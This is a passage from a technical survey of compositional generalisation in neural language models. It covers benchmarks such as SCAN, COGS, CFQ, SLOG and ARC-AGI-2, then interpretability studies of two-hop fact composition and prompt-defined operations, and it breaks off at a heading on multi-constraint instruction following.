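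Other researchers soon questioned how much success or failure on SCAN can show. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that the benchmark does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Some later systems reached 100% on SCAN using built-in symbolic components, but Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber note in *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) that methods designed for SCAN brought limited gains on other datasets.

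### New pairs of functions in PCFG SET

Hupkes and colleagues included a transformer in their comparison. Their benchmark, PCFG SET, consists of commands that edit strings of letters. In "append swap F G H , repeat I J", "swap" exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, "repeat" turns I J into I J I J, and "append" joins the two results into the correct output, H G F I J I J.

That command would be in the test set of their systematicity test, because it contains "append swap", one of four pairs of functions they withheld from training. The others are "swap repeat", "append remove_second" and "repeat remove_second". A training command could contain both functions of a withheld pair if they were not adjacent. The transformer got 72% of the test commands exactly right, compared with 56% for a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring words in stages) and 53% for an LSTM. On an ordinary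 test the three scored 92%, 85% and 79%, so withholding the four pairs lowered each score by at least 20 points. On commands longer than those in training, the transformer scored 50% and the LSTM 30%.

Two of their other tests bear more directly on reuse. In one, they invented synonyms for existing words, with one member of each pair appearing only in very short commands, and checked whether replacing a word with its synonym changed the model's output. The transformer's output stayed the same 90% of the time and the LSTM's 60%. The test resembles the "jump" split, and the result suggests that the LSTM's trouble with rarely combined words does not extend fully to transformers. But the synonym test is easier, because "jump" has no exact synonym whose use the model could copy.

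The second test compared the model's answer to a nested command with its answer when it had to process the inner parts separately first. If a model computes "repeat I J" the same way on its own and inside a longer command, the two answers should usually agree. The transformer's answers agreed only 54% of the time, despite its 92% accuracy on the ordinary test. Length may explain some of the disagreement, because strings in the training commands had at most five letters and the result of an inner step can be longer. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the transformer often did not work through the parts in the way the notation implies.

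### Measuring how new a combination is in CFQ

Researchers chose what to withhold in each of the SCAN and PCFG SET splits. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) devised a numerical measure of how much a split tests new combinations. They applied it to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a model must translate into database queries. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 is a placeholder for a name, becomes `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`.

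*Measuring Compositional Generalization* calls the basic elements of a dataset *atoms* and the ways of combining them *compounds*. Suppose we train a model on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then test it on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The names, verbs and question patterns are the same in both sets, but the test set combines them in new ways. In CFQ, the paper's benchmark, the atoms are the 443 rules that generate the questions and queries, and the compounds are structures formed by applying several rules together.

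A good split gives the atoms similar frequencies in training and test while making the compounds as different as possible. To measure the difference, let *p*ₖ be the share of item *k* in the training data and *q*ₖ its share in the test data. The divergence is then:

*D* = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ^α *q*ₖ^(1−α)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the training and test distributions equally. For compounds they use 0.1, because whether a compound occurs in training matters more than whether it occurs equally often in both sets.

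The effect of α is easiest to see with only two compounds. If the second makes up 90% of the test data and 10% of the training data, the compound divergence is just 0.15. If we remove it from the training data altogether, the divergence jumps to 0.87. (With α at 0.5, the values would be 0.40 and 0.68.)

Keysers and colleagues used a search algorithm to make the compound divergence of their splits as high as they could while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The resulting *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7. With about 96,000 training questions, an LSTM with attention got 14.9% of the test queries right, a transformer got 17.9%, and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same weights in every layer, got 18.9%. All three scored above 97% on a random split. Accuracy was even lower on MCD splits of SCAN, at 6.1% for the LSTM and 1.1% for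 the transformer.

Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in CFQ scores, whereas the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for 11% to 22%. The models' most common error was to leave out part of the question. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best model produced a query that omitted "female". A chatbot given several instructions may make the same kind of error and meet all the conditions but one.

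One weakness of the method is that a split with high divergence need not correspond to any recognisable difference in language. Kim and Linzen (2020) make this objection in *COGS*. They instead choose particular gaps that an English speaker could fill, and exclude those combinations from training.

### New words and new structures in COGS

In COGS, a model translates an English sentence into a logical form. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat and it smiles. The subscripts are the positions of "cat" and "smiled" in the sentence, counting from zero.

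The benchmark has 21 kinds of withheld combination, with 1,000 test sentences for each. In 18 of them, the structure of the sentence is familiar but a word appears in a new place. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the model must then interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen call this *lexical generalisation*.

The other three kinds test *structural generalisation*, where the sentence structure is new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two involve deeper nesting, either of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") or of phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table..."). Training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, and test sentences have three to twelve.

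A transformer scored 35% on the withheld combinations, an ordinary LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions 16%. All had scored at least 96% on an ordinary test. Almost all the successes were in lexical generalisation, and scores on structural generalisation were at or near zero. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help. Raising the number of training examples for each isolated word from one to 100 helped considerably, but only with lexical generalisation.

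Long outputs can explain part of the structural failure. In 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting, the model ended its output too early. But the models also failed on sentences with short logical forms, such as "The cake on the table burned."

Because 18 of the 21 kinds of cases are lexical, a model could get every structural case wrong and still score 86% overall.

### What better training changed

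Csordás and colleagues suspected that the transformers in these studies had performed badly because researchers had trained them with settings copied from machine translation. They retrained the models with a few changes and got much better results on some tests.

| Test | Earlier transformers | Best result after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| PCFG SET, new pairs of functions | 72% | 96% |
| PCFG SET, longer commands | 50% | 85% |
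| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| SCAN, training on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| SCAN, training on up to 22 actions | 0% | 20% |
| CFQ, average of the MCD splits | 19% | 20% |

On COGS, the most important change was longer training. Kim and Linzen had used *early stopping*, the common practice of ending training once performance on a set of ordinary examples stops improving. But the models soon get almost all the ordinary examples right, while their accuracy on the withheld combinations may still be rising. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else, the score rose from 35% to 65%. Longer training also accounted for much of the gain on new pairs in PCFG SET. Increasing training from 25 passes through the data to about 237 raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

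Another change was to the relative scale of two vectors that a transformer adds together, one for each token and one for its position. The model generalises less well if the position vectors are too large or too small compared with the token vectors. In one comparison on COGS, generalisation accuracy varied between 62% and 80% depending only on the scaling. Accuracy on ordinary examples was 100% either way, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either setting.

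They also replaced absolute positions ("this is the ninth token") with relative ones ("this token is three before that one"). This mattered most on SCAN's length split, where the earlier models had learned to end their answers at particular positions.

Sharing weights between layers, as a Universal Transformer does, could make reuse easier. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has separate weights, so the model may learn to carry out "swap" in its second layer but be unable to do so in its fourth. If the training commands contain only some orders of operations, each layer may learn only some of the operations. With shared weights, whatever the model learns in one layer is available in all of them. Universal Transformers got the highest scores on PCFG SET but did slightly worse than ordinary transformers on COGS, so sharing weights does not improve results on every benchmark.

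Kim and Linzen's 35% was accurate for the models they trained, but very similar transformers could do far better. The 81% may slightly overstate the method's performance, because COGS has no separate set of withheld combinations for choosing settings, so Csordás and colleagues had to look at test results while developing their changes. This is less of a concern for the 65%, which came from a single change to the original code.

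The new methods barely changed scores when training was limited to SCAN commands of up to 22 actions. This limit removes some combinations from training entirely, and these make up 80% of the test. With a limit of 26 actions, the test commands are new mainly in their length, and the best model got everything right. So the new methods can produce longer answers but still can't handle combinations with no examples in training. The same is true of CFQ, where the test data consist of unfamiliar compounds by design.

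A model could score 81% on COGS while failing on nearly all new structures. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) lists a 2021 model that scored 82% overall. It averaged 96% on the lexical cases and scored 0%, 0% and 1% on the structural ones.

### Pretrained models and the harder cases in SLOG

A pretrained model starts with information that the first SCAN and COGS models lacked. The LSTM in the "jump" experiment had to learn from a single one-word command that "jump" is a verb like "walk", whereas a model pretrained on English text has seen both words in thousands of similar sentences. The "jump" split therefore no longer tests whether such a model can reuse a primitive learned in only one context. A good result would show that the model can apply its knowledge of English verbs to a new task, which is useful, but it wouldn't show whether the network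 could have formed a reusable state from SCAN alone.

On COGS, pretraining has helped models generalize to new uses of words much more than to new sentence structures. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* describes experiments with T5, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned on COGS sentences. When T5 had to output a sentence's grammatical structure instead of its meaning, it averaged 99% on the lexical cases and between 5% and 9% on the structural ones. When it only had to label each word's part of speech, it scored between 0% and 4% on the structural cases. Labelling words requires no logical notation, so unfamiliarity with the notation cannot fully explain the structural failures.

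SLOG, a benchmark from 2023, extends COGS with 17 kinds of structural generalisation. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), which describes SLOG as the current standard test of this ability, they fall into four groups: deeper nesting, modifiers in new positions, a new kind of relative clause, and questions. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, reprints the original scores for a transformer trained from scratch and for two pretrained models, T5 and LLaMA. Some of them are:

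| | Trained from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses nested 3 deep | 55.2% | 60.9% | 98.1% |
| Clauses nested 5–12 deep | 0.9% | 5.3% | 12.1% |
| Clauses nested 5–12 deep in mid-sentence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "On the table" modifying a subject | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% |
| All 17 kinds | 27.1% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

Pretraining clearly helped, particularly with nesting only slightly deeper than in training, but most of the difficulty remained. More targeted pretraining can help further. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that two versions of T5 with extra pretraining on rearranging sentence structure outperformed ordinary T5 by 8 and 14 percentage points on mid-sentence clauses nested at least five deep.

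AM-Parser has the highest overall score that Wei lists, 70.8%. It uses a neural network to assign a grammatical type to each word, then combines the words using hand-written rules. It is perfect or nearly perfect on all the nesting cases but scores 0% on one kind of relative clause because its rules cannot express that structure.

Wei's system scores 67.3% without hand-written rules for combining types. It adds a small network to a pretrained language model, and this network repeatedly updates each word's state using only the word's immediate neighbours. The network learns from grammatical types derived from the correct answers, and a fixed procedure then builds the logical form. T5 and LLaMA had to write out the logical form themselves, so their scores are only loosely comparable with Wei's.

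The system scored 41.4% on questions that contain modified nouns. Wei sorted the 1,000 questions by grammatical pattern and found that the system got every question right in six patterns and every question wrong in the other four. It could parse "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" but not "What did a mouse award to a girl?", where the object moves to the front, which changes what the verb combines with. A score of 40% can be the average of cases the model has mastered and cases it cannot do at all, so it helps to check for this before describing the score as weak generalisation.

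It is less certain why those four patterns fail. Wei attributes the failures to training data that contain no questions or relative clauses, so that the system never sees a verb in this altered form. But SLOG's training data probably do include some questions, and the failures may depend on which ones. A transformer trained from scratch on SLOG got 97.1% of simple questions about the subject right, which it could hardly have done without having seen the word "who". Wei also says that the training set has 32,755 examples and is identical to that of COGS, whereas Kim and Linzen report 24,155 for COGS.

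### Current models and ARC-AGI-2

The scores for T5 and LLaMA date from 2023, so we can infer very little from them about what the strongest models of 2026 could do on SLOG. A high score from a current model might also reflect leakage of test answers into its training data, because Lake and Baroni put SCAN online with its answers, and Kim and Linzen did the same with COGS. A model could also have learned the rules from the published papers.

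ARC-AGI-2 is a more recent benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to infer how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. Some tasks combine several rules by design. A task might require moving every shape to the nearest edge and recolouring it according to its size. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

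That is a very large change in behaviour in fourteen months. Failures on SCAN or COGS don't show that present models cannot combine rules in unfamiliar problems, at least when they can infer the rules from examples. The foundation also scores models on unpublished tasks, so copied answers are a less likely explanation than on the older benchmarks.

ARC-AGI-2 does not control what the models trained on. In PCFG SET, we know that "append" and "swap" each occurred in training and that "append swap" did not. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which grid rules GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on, or whether its training combined them in the same ways as the test. A developer can generate many similar puzzles, and a model trained on enough of them might encounter few new pairs of rules in the test.

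The score also doesn't show where the combining takes place. A model that writes out its reasoning can apply the first rule, record the resulting grid as text, and read it back before applying the second. It must be able to apply each rule to a written grid, but it need not represent both rules in a single activation. It could also propose several candidate rules and discard those that don't fit the examples. Either method could solve a two-rule task that the model would fail if it had to answer immediately.

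## Chaining two known facts or functions

The simplest way to make a model apply one rule and then another is to ask a question that joins two facts. Suppose we ask when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born. The model can find the author, John Boyne, and then find his year of birth, 1971. If *x* is the title, *f* gives a book's author and *g* gives a person's year of birth, the answer is:

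*y* = *g*(*f*(*x*))

The intermediate result *f*(*x*), John Boyne, is the *bridge value*. "French" and "verse" can each affect an answer independently, but *g* requires an author as input. A model with a reusable representation of John Boyne should form the same state whichever of his books we mention, and should be able to get his birth year or nationality from that state.

Models often answer a question that combines two facts incorrectly even when they get both facts right. Press and colleagues documented this in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), where they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The *compositionality gap* is how often a model gets the full question wrong when it gets each step right.

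Suppose we test 100 books. The model names the right author for 80 and, when given the author's name, the right birth year for 70. It gets both right for 60 books. When we give it only the title and ask for the author's birth year, it is right for 27 of those 60, so the gap is 33/60, or 55%. We exclude the other 40 books because a wrong answer about them might only mean that the model lacked one of the facts. We don't need the independence baseline because we observed which books passed both single tests. The gap would be zero if the model did both steps as reliably in the combined question as it does separately.

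### The size of the gap

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on 18 tasks. Some join two facts, such as movie to director to birth year. Others join operations on words or numbers, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, or adding 100 and doubling the result. Each prompt consists of ten solved examples and a new input, with no instruction. In a task about books, for example, the model sees ten titles, each followed by a year, and then an eleventh title.

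The 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had a gap of 20% to 100%, depending on the task. Its success on the separate steps did not predict how well it did on their compositions. Across tasks, the correlation between the two had an *r*² of 0.00, meaning that a straight-line relationship explained almost none of the variation.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

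| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less, and the gap did not shrink between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had smaller gaps. The difference between GPT-4o and o4-mini is hard to attribute to written steps alone, because OpenAI has not disclosed how else the two models differ. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

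The prompts probably make the gap look larger than it is, because some of the errors came from failing to recognise the task. A model given ten titles and ten years has to infer that the years are authors' birth years and not, for example, publication dates. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model came much closer to closing it.

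### Correct answers with and without a bridge value

A model that gets the composition right may still not have computed the bridge value. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for it using the *logit lens*, which applies the transformer's last step, scoring every token in the vocabulary, to activations from earlier layers. This gives a ranking of tokens at each layer. A token's reciprocal rank is 1 divided by its rank, so "authentic" has a reciprocal rank of 1 if it ranks first in a middle layer and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth.

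On the antonym task, the smaller Llama 3 model usually behaved as a two-step account predicts. If it gets from "bogus" to "auténtico" in two steps, for example, the English word "authentic" should rise to a high rank in the middle layers and the Spanish word should overtake it later. On the movie task, however, the model usually reached the director's birth year with no detectable trace of the director. Most correct answers clearly fit one pattern or the other, since in 82% of them the highest reciprocal rank of the bridge value was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

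How strongly a task showed a bridge value was only weakly related to how accurately the model performed it (*r*² = 0.22). The relationship between the model's input and output vectors was a better predictor. Each token has an output vector, which the model compares with its final activation to compute the token's score. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector that could be added to any input's vector to reach the output vector of its answer. The better this worked, the weaker the trace of the bridge value (*r*² = 0.65). Perhaps the model learns some compositions, such as "movie to director's birth year", as a single relation, without first identifying the director.

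This explanation is plausible, but the correlation covers only twelve tasks, and it fell to 0.30 with another method of decoding the activations. Different years may also have similar output vectors, in which case one shift could bring every movie close to the right answer without distinguishing 1942 from 1946.

A missing trace is also weak evidence that the bridge value is absent, because the model could store it in a form the logit lens can't read. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore patched activations between tasks that share a first step. For example, they could have the model translate the antonym of "philosophical" into German, take the activation where that antonym, "practical", is most visible, and insert it while the model is translating the antonym of "bogus" into Spanish. If the Spanish translation step uses that activation as input, the answer should move towards the Spanish for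 "practical".

On average, patching shifted the answer only partly toward the Spanish translation of the new antonym. On the paper's scale, the original answer lost 0.95, while the Spanish translation gained 0.20 and the German translation gained 0.24. So the patched activation carried an antonym that the Spanish step could use, along with some information about translating into German. Patching had less effect in cases where no bridge value was normally detectable, which supports the view that the model answered those cases by a different route.

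A model can therefore answer a composed question correctly without using an intermediate representation. If it has stored "*The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, 1971" as a single association, it can pass the test without representing John Boyne.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without combining the two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because her name often appears near that phrase in its training text, or because the United States is a common answer. The paper excludes questions where the first and last items, here Johansson and the United States, might have appeared together in training. This removes one kind of leakage, but a model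 could still guess correctly.

Another remedy is to invent the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on fictional facts. The models failed to combine two fictional facts but could combine a fictional fact with a real one. Some models can therefore combine facts that never appeared together, but fine-tuning on two isolated facts does not seem to be enough.

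### A bridge value that later layers cannot use

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates what is missing by training a transformer from scratch on invented facts. The facts involve 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations that lead to other entities, which gives 40,000 facts. The eight-layer model trains on every fact separately and on 273,600 two-step questions, which use only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appear in training only by themselves.

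The test questions fall into four kinds, depending on whether each of the two facts had appeared in any training composition. In every case, the model had trained on both facts separately but not on their combination.

| First fact used in training compositions | Second fact used in training compositions | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with reused layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
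| No | Yes | Improved later in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary transformer succeeded only if the second fact had appeared in two-step questions during training. In our example, it could answer a two-step question about a new book by John Boyne if its training had included other two-step questions that ended with his birth year. If his birth year had appeared only in single-fact questions, it could not do this for any of his books.

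Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the model formed a consistent representation of the bridge value. The logit lens showed the bridge value clearly by layer 5, at the position of the first relation. They replaced the activation at that point in a two-step question with an activation for the same entity from a different single fact. For example, the question might ask when the writer of one John Boyne book was born, and the inserted activation might come from a fact about another of his books. If the model still answers with his birth year, the two activations are interchangeable for this purpose.

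Early in training, the swap usually spoiled the answer, so the model had separate states for "the author of book A" and "the author of book B" even when they were the same person. Later, the answer usually stayed correct after the swap. For facts that had appeared in compositions, swaps began to work at about the time the model began to answer questions that combined such facts in new ways. For the other facts, swaps began to work later, when the model also began to answer the questions in the second row of the table. Inserting random noise harmed the answers, so the model depended on that activation. The timing does not prove that consistent states caused the improvement, but a model could hardly apply the same second step to every book by an author without something like them.

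The failures occur after the model retrieves the bridge value. When we ask directly for John Boyne's birth year, his name is in the input, and the lower layers can retrieve 1971 by layer 5. The upper layers only have to convert that result into an output token. When we ask for the birth year of the book's author, the lower layers retrieve John Boyne, and the upper layers have to retrieve his birth year. Because the layers have separate weights, the upper ones learn his birth year only if training includes questions where he is the bridge value.

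Two findings support this explanation. A simple linear mapping reproduced the computation after layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-step questions, as we would expect if the upper layers do substantial computation only for two-step questions. Zhang and colleagues also gave the upper layers extra training on the isolated facts, using internal states as inputs in place of tokens. This substantially improved the model's performance on the two-step questions it had been failing, although the extra training included no two-step questions.

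Different questions can therefore share a bridge representation without sharing the computation that uses it. The state for John Boyne meets the first two requirements for reuse because it is present and has a consistent form whichever book leads to him. It fails the third because later layers can use it to find only some facts about him. An experimenter who checked only that the same state appeared in every question would wrongly predict that the model could answer all of them.

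Zhang and colleagues fixed this by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model runs the same layers twice. The first pass finds John Boyne, and the second can look up his birth year with the weights that answer direct questions about him. This requires the state after the first pass to resemble an ordinary input, and in the looped model it did. The cosine similarity between the bridge state in layer 5 and the usual state for that entity in layer 1 was 0.81, compared with about 0 in the ordinary model.

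Csordás and colleagues had proposed sharing weights between layers for a similar reason, with mixed results on older benchmarks. Sharing weights also reuses one operation at several points in a computation, which Chang and colleagues expected to go beyond substitution. The looped models did worse on facts written in ordinary language. They scored between 62% and 79% when the second fact had appeared only by itself, depending on the architecture and on whether the first fact had appeared in compositions. These models were trained for the purpose, so we can't tell from these results how much looping would help a large pretrained model.

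Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit using biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. Their small GPT-2 models learned 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. They then added two-step material about some of the people to the pretraining text, in nine formats. With the best format, the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people in this group who were not included in its question training. For people who appeared only in biographies, it scored 1%, though it still got 82% of the single facts about them right.

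Some of the 76% may be recall, because the pretraining text had already joined the facts about those people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to compose facts. Material that always named the friend did not help by itself, and the models answered only 2% of the test questions correctly. Material that left the name out raised the score to 54%. So text that spells out both steps may not prepare a model to answer when the middle step is missing.

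### A missing bridge value that patching can supply

Pretrained models can have the opposite problem. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned language models on changed facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models repeated the new fact almost every time. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often gave the old country's head of state or answered "Japan". They answered about 30% of 213 such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains before the facts changed.

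In this case, the second step worked, but the first step gave it the wrong input. The models read the country from their middle layers, where the state for "the country she is a citizen of" still resembled the old country. Fine-tuning had mostly affected the end of the computation, where the model produces its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the state at the layer where the model finishes reading the country was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases, up from 23% before fine-tuning.

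Shi then replaced that state with the one the original model forms when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The head-of-state computation could therefore use an internal state for Japan taken from a different sentence, which is good evidence of reuse. The replacement worked only if it was made early enough, because the second step had already begun by the late layers. Even the unedited model got only 68% right when given the correct state, so a bad bridge value does not explain every failure.

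Shi also added a penalty during fine-tuning that pulls the state for "the country she is a citizen of" towards the model's state for Japan. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 71% in Qwen2.5-7B, higher than its accuracy for the facts it had learned in pretraining.

The failures that Shi and Zhang's group studied have different internal causes, although in both cases the model gives each fact separately and gets the joined question wrong. Zhang's transformer had the correct bridge state but lacked the second fact in its upper layers, while Shi's models had access to the second fact but had the wrong bridge state. Shi's result may also explain why a real fact can help. A model is likely to have seen facts about Japan in training in many sentences that refer to the country indirectly, which would give its later layers the training that Zhang's transformer lacked.

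### Longer chains without written reasoning

Newer models still show the gap when they have to answer immediately. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, using chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. They kept a chain only if the model answered each individual fact in it correctly, and they removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as those where the database linked the first item directly to the third. Three of the models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly from memory, a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%. With four or more facts, these three models answered at most 12% correctly.

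The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every item an invented name, so that the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen irrelevant chains with the same relations. All three models answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94% of those with three steps. The Kimi model got 81% right at four steps, 58% at five and 29% at six. The large improvement over answering from memory suggests that the errors there are not mainly caused by a general inability to apply one relation after another. Attention at any layer can reach the token positions of a fact in the prompt, but a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

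However, models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. On random networks of two-letter labels, the same models named a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. The two-link task is harder than following a chain because the model must choose among several paths and check that no direct link exists.

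Training also matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing. Detkov and colleagues' models answered every two-step question correctly from a much more crowded prompt, so this failure is not a fixed limit of transformers. We can't tell from the two sets of results which difference in training or size explains their success.

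*Think Fast* (2026) reports that the strongest models can reliably track data over five or six steps on a lookup benchmark without written reasoning. That is well beyond what Detkov and colleagues found for recall from memory, and slightly beyond what they found for facts in the prompt.

Longer chains also make it harder to tell from decoded activations whether a model works step by step. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that the older models GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. If a model finds each item in turn, bridge values should become readable in earlier layers than the answer. In two-step questions they generally did. But in four-step questions, on average, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last token in layer 4.2, and the first bridge value became readable at the subject of the question only in layer 5.6. The paper attributes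 this to early layers retrieving many associated facts at once and later layers selecting among them. If so, a readable bridge value may be one of many associations, and only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on it.

### Combining operations from examples in the prompt

The second function can also be an operation that the prompt defines by example instead of a stored fact, so an experimenter can introduce primitives that have no established meaning for the model. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses arbitrary symbols for familiar operations. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap their order". The correct output for "\* Rich Humble #" is therefore "Proud Poor". The prompt includes examples of each operation separately and sometimes a few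 of both together.

For most of the twelve models, adding examples of the single operations made the combined task harder. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30. Adding examples of the combined task helped.

In its wrong answers, a model often carried out only one of the operations. When the prompt included more examples of finding opposites, the model was more likely to find the opposites but leave the words in their original order. This suggests that it treated the combined request as another instance of whichever example it resembled. The resemblance depended mainly on the symbols. When Liu and colleagues used an unrelated symbol in the combined examples and the test question, extra examples of the single operations made little difference.

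These errors provide little evidence about whether the models have reusable states for "opposite" and "swap", because when a model applies only one operation, the other can't affect the output. They also can't come from applying the operations in the wrong order, since swapping first and then finding opposites gives the same result.

Liu and colleagues also analysed how many examples a learner needs in principle. Suppose there are 100 possible operations and a task uses three in sequence. A learner that treats the whole task as one unknown function must choose among 100³, or a million, candidates. A learner that can match examples to steps only has to make three separate choices among 100. In their bounds, the first learner needs a number of combined examples that grows in proportion to the number of steps to reach a given accuracy. For the same accuracy, the second needs a number of examples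 for each step that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The models in the experiment had suitable examples but apparently did not match them to steps.

### What written reasoning changes

A model that may write intermediate steps can handle our first question like a two-rule ARC-AGI-2 task, by writing down the first result and reading it back. Once it has written "The author is John Boyne", it can start again from its first layer and look up the birth year as it would for a direct question. In Zhang's ordinary transformer, this would turn each failing question into two questions of a kind it had already learned to answer, and its upper layers would not need to store anything about John Boyne.

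Letting the model write out its reasoning makes the test easier, but success is then no longer evidence that the model can pass an intermediate result internally from one step to the next. This may not matter to a developer who wants correct answers, but an experimenter studying internal representations should report results with and without written steps.

Models still make some errors when they write out the steps. When Liu and colleagues replaced their combined examples with worked ones that show the result of each operation, the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 77.2% to 92.2%, but that of Llama 2 70B fell from 80.8% to 77.6%. On the request "\* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It should then have only swapped the words, but it also replaced them with their opposites again, ending with "Respect Grow".

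They then labelled the steps in every example and marked those that a single-operation example leaves out. This raised the smaller DeepSeek-distilled model's accuracy from 60.7% with ordinary worked examples to 75.1%. It made almost no difference for Llama 3.3 70B, which was already doing well. For some models, then, the main difficulty was knowing which operation belonged to which step.

The model may also have reached the answer by a direct association and written a plausible explanation alongside it, so we can't assume that the answer depends on the written steps. To test this, we can change the written name from John Boyne to another author and let the model continue. If it gives the other author's birth year, the second step uses the written name. If it still gives 1971, it probably relied on the title or on something it computed before writing the name.

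Even with written reasoning switched off, the amount of computation a model can do still depends on the prompt. In *Think Fast*, repeating the question once in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the lookup benchmark by about 5.5 points, although further repeats gave no clear gain. The extra tokens contain no new information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. A fair comparison between two models should therefore use the same prompt, number of repeats and limit on what the model may write before its answer.

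## Following several instructions at once

A single answer to the request "answer in French, in verse, in at most 100 words" has to meet all three conditions. The conditions have no set order, unlike a chain of two functions, where the second needs the result of the first. Researchers who write benchmarks for such requests call each condition a *constraint*, and *k* is the number of constraints in one request.

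The *per-constraint pass rate* is the share of constraints that a model's answers meet, and the *joint pass rate* is the share of answers that meet all *k* constraints. As with two conditions, the joint rate depends on how much the failures overlap. Suppose a model answers eight requests with eight constraints each and breaks eight of the 64 constraints, for a per-constraint rate of 87.5%. Its joint rate is zero if every answer breaks one constraint, and 87.5% if a single answer breaks all eight.

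### The Constraint Saturation Evaluation

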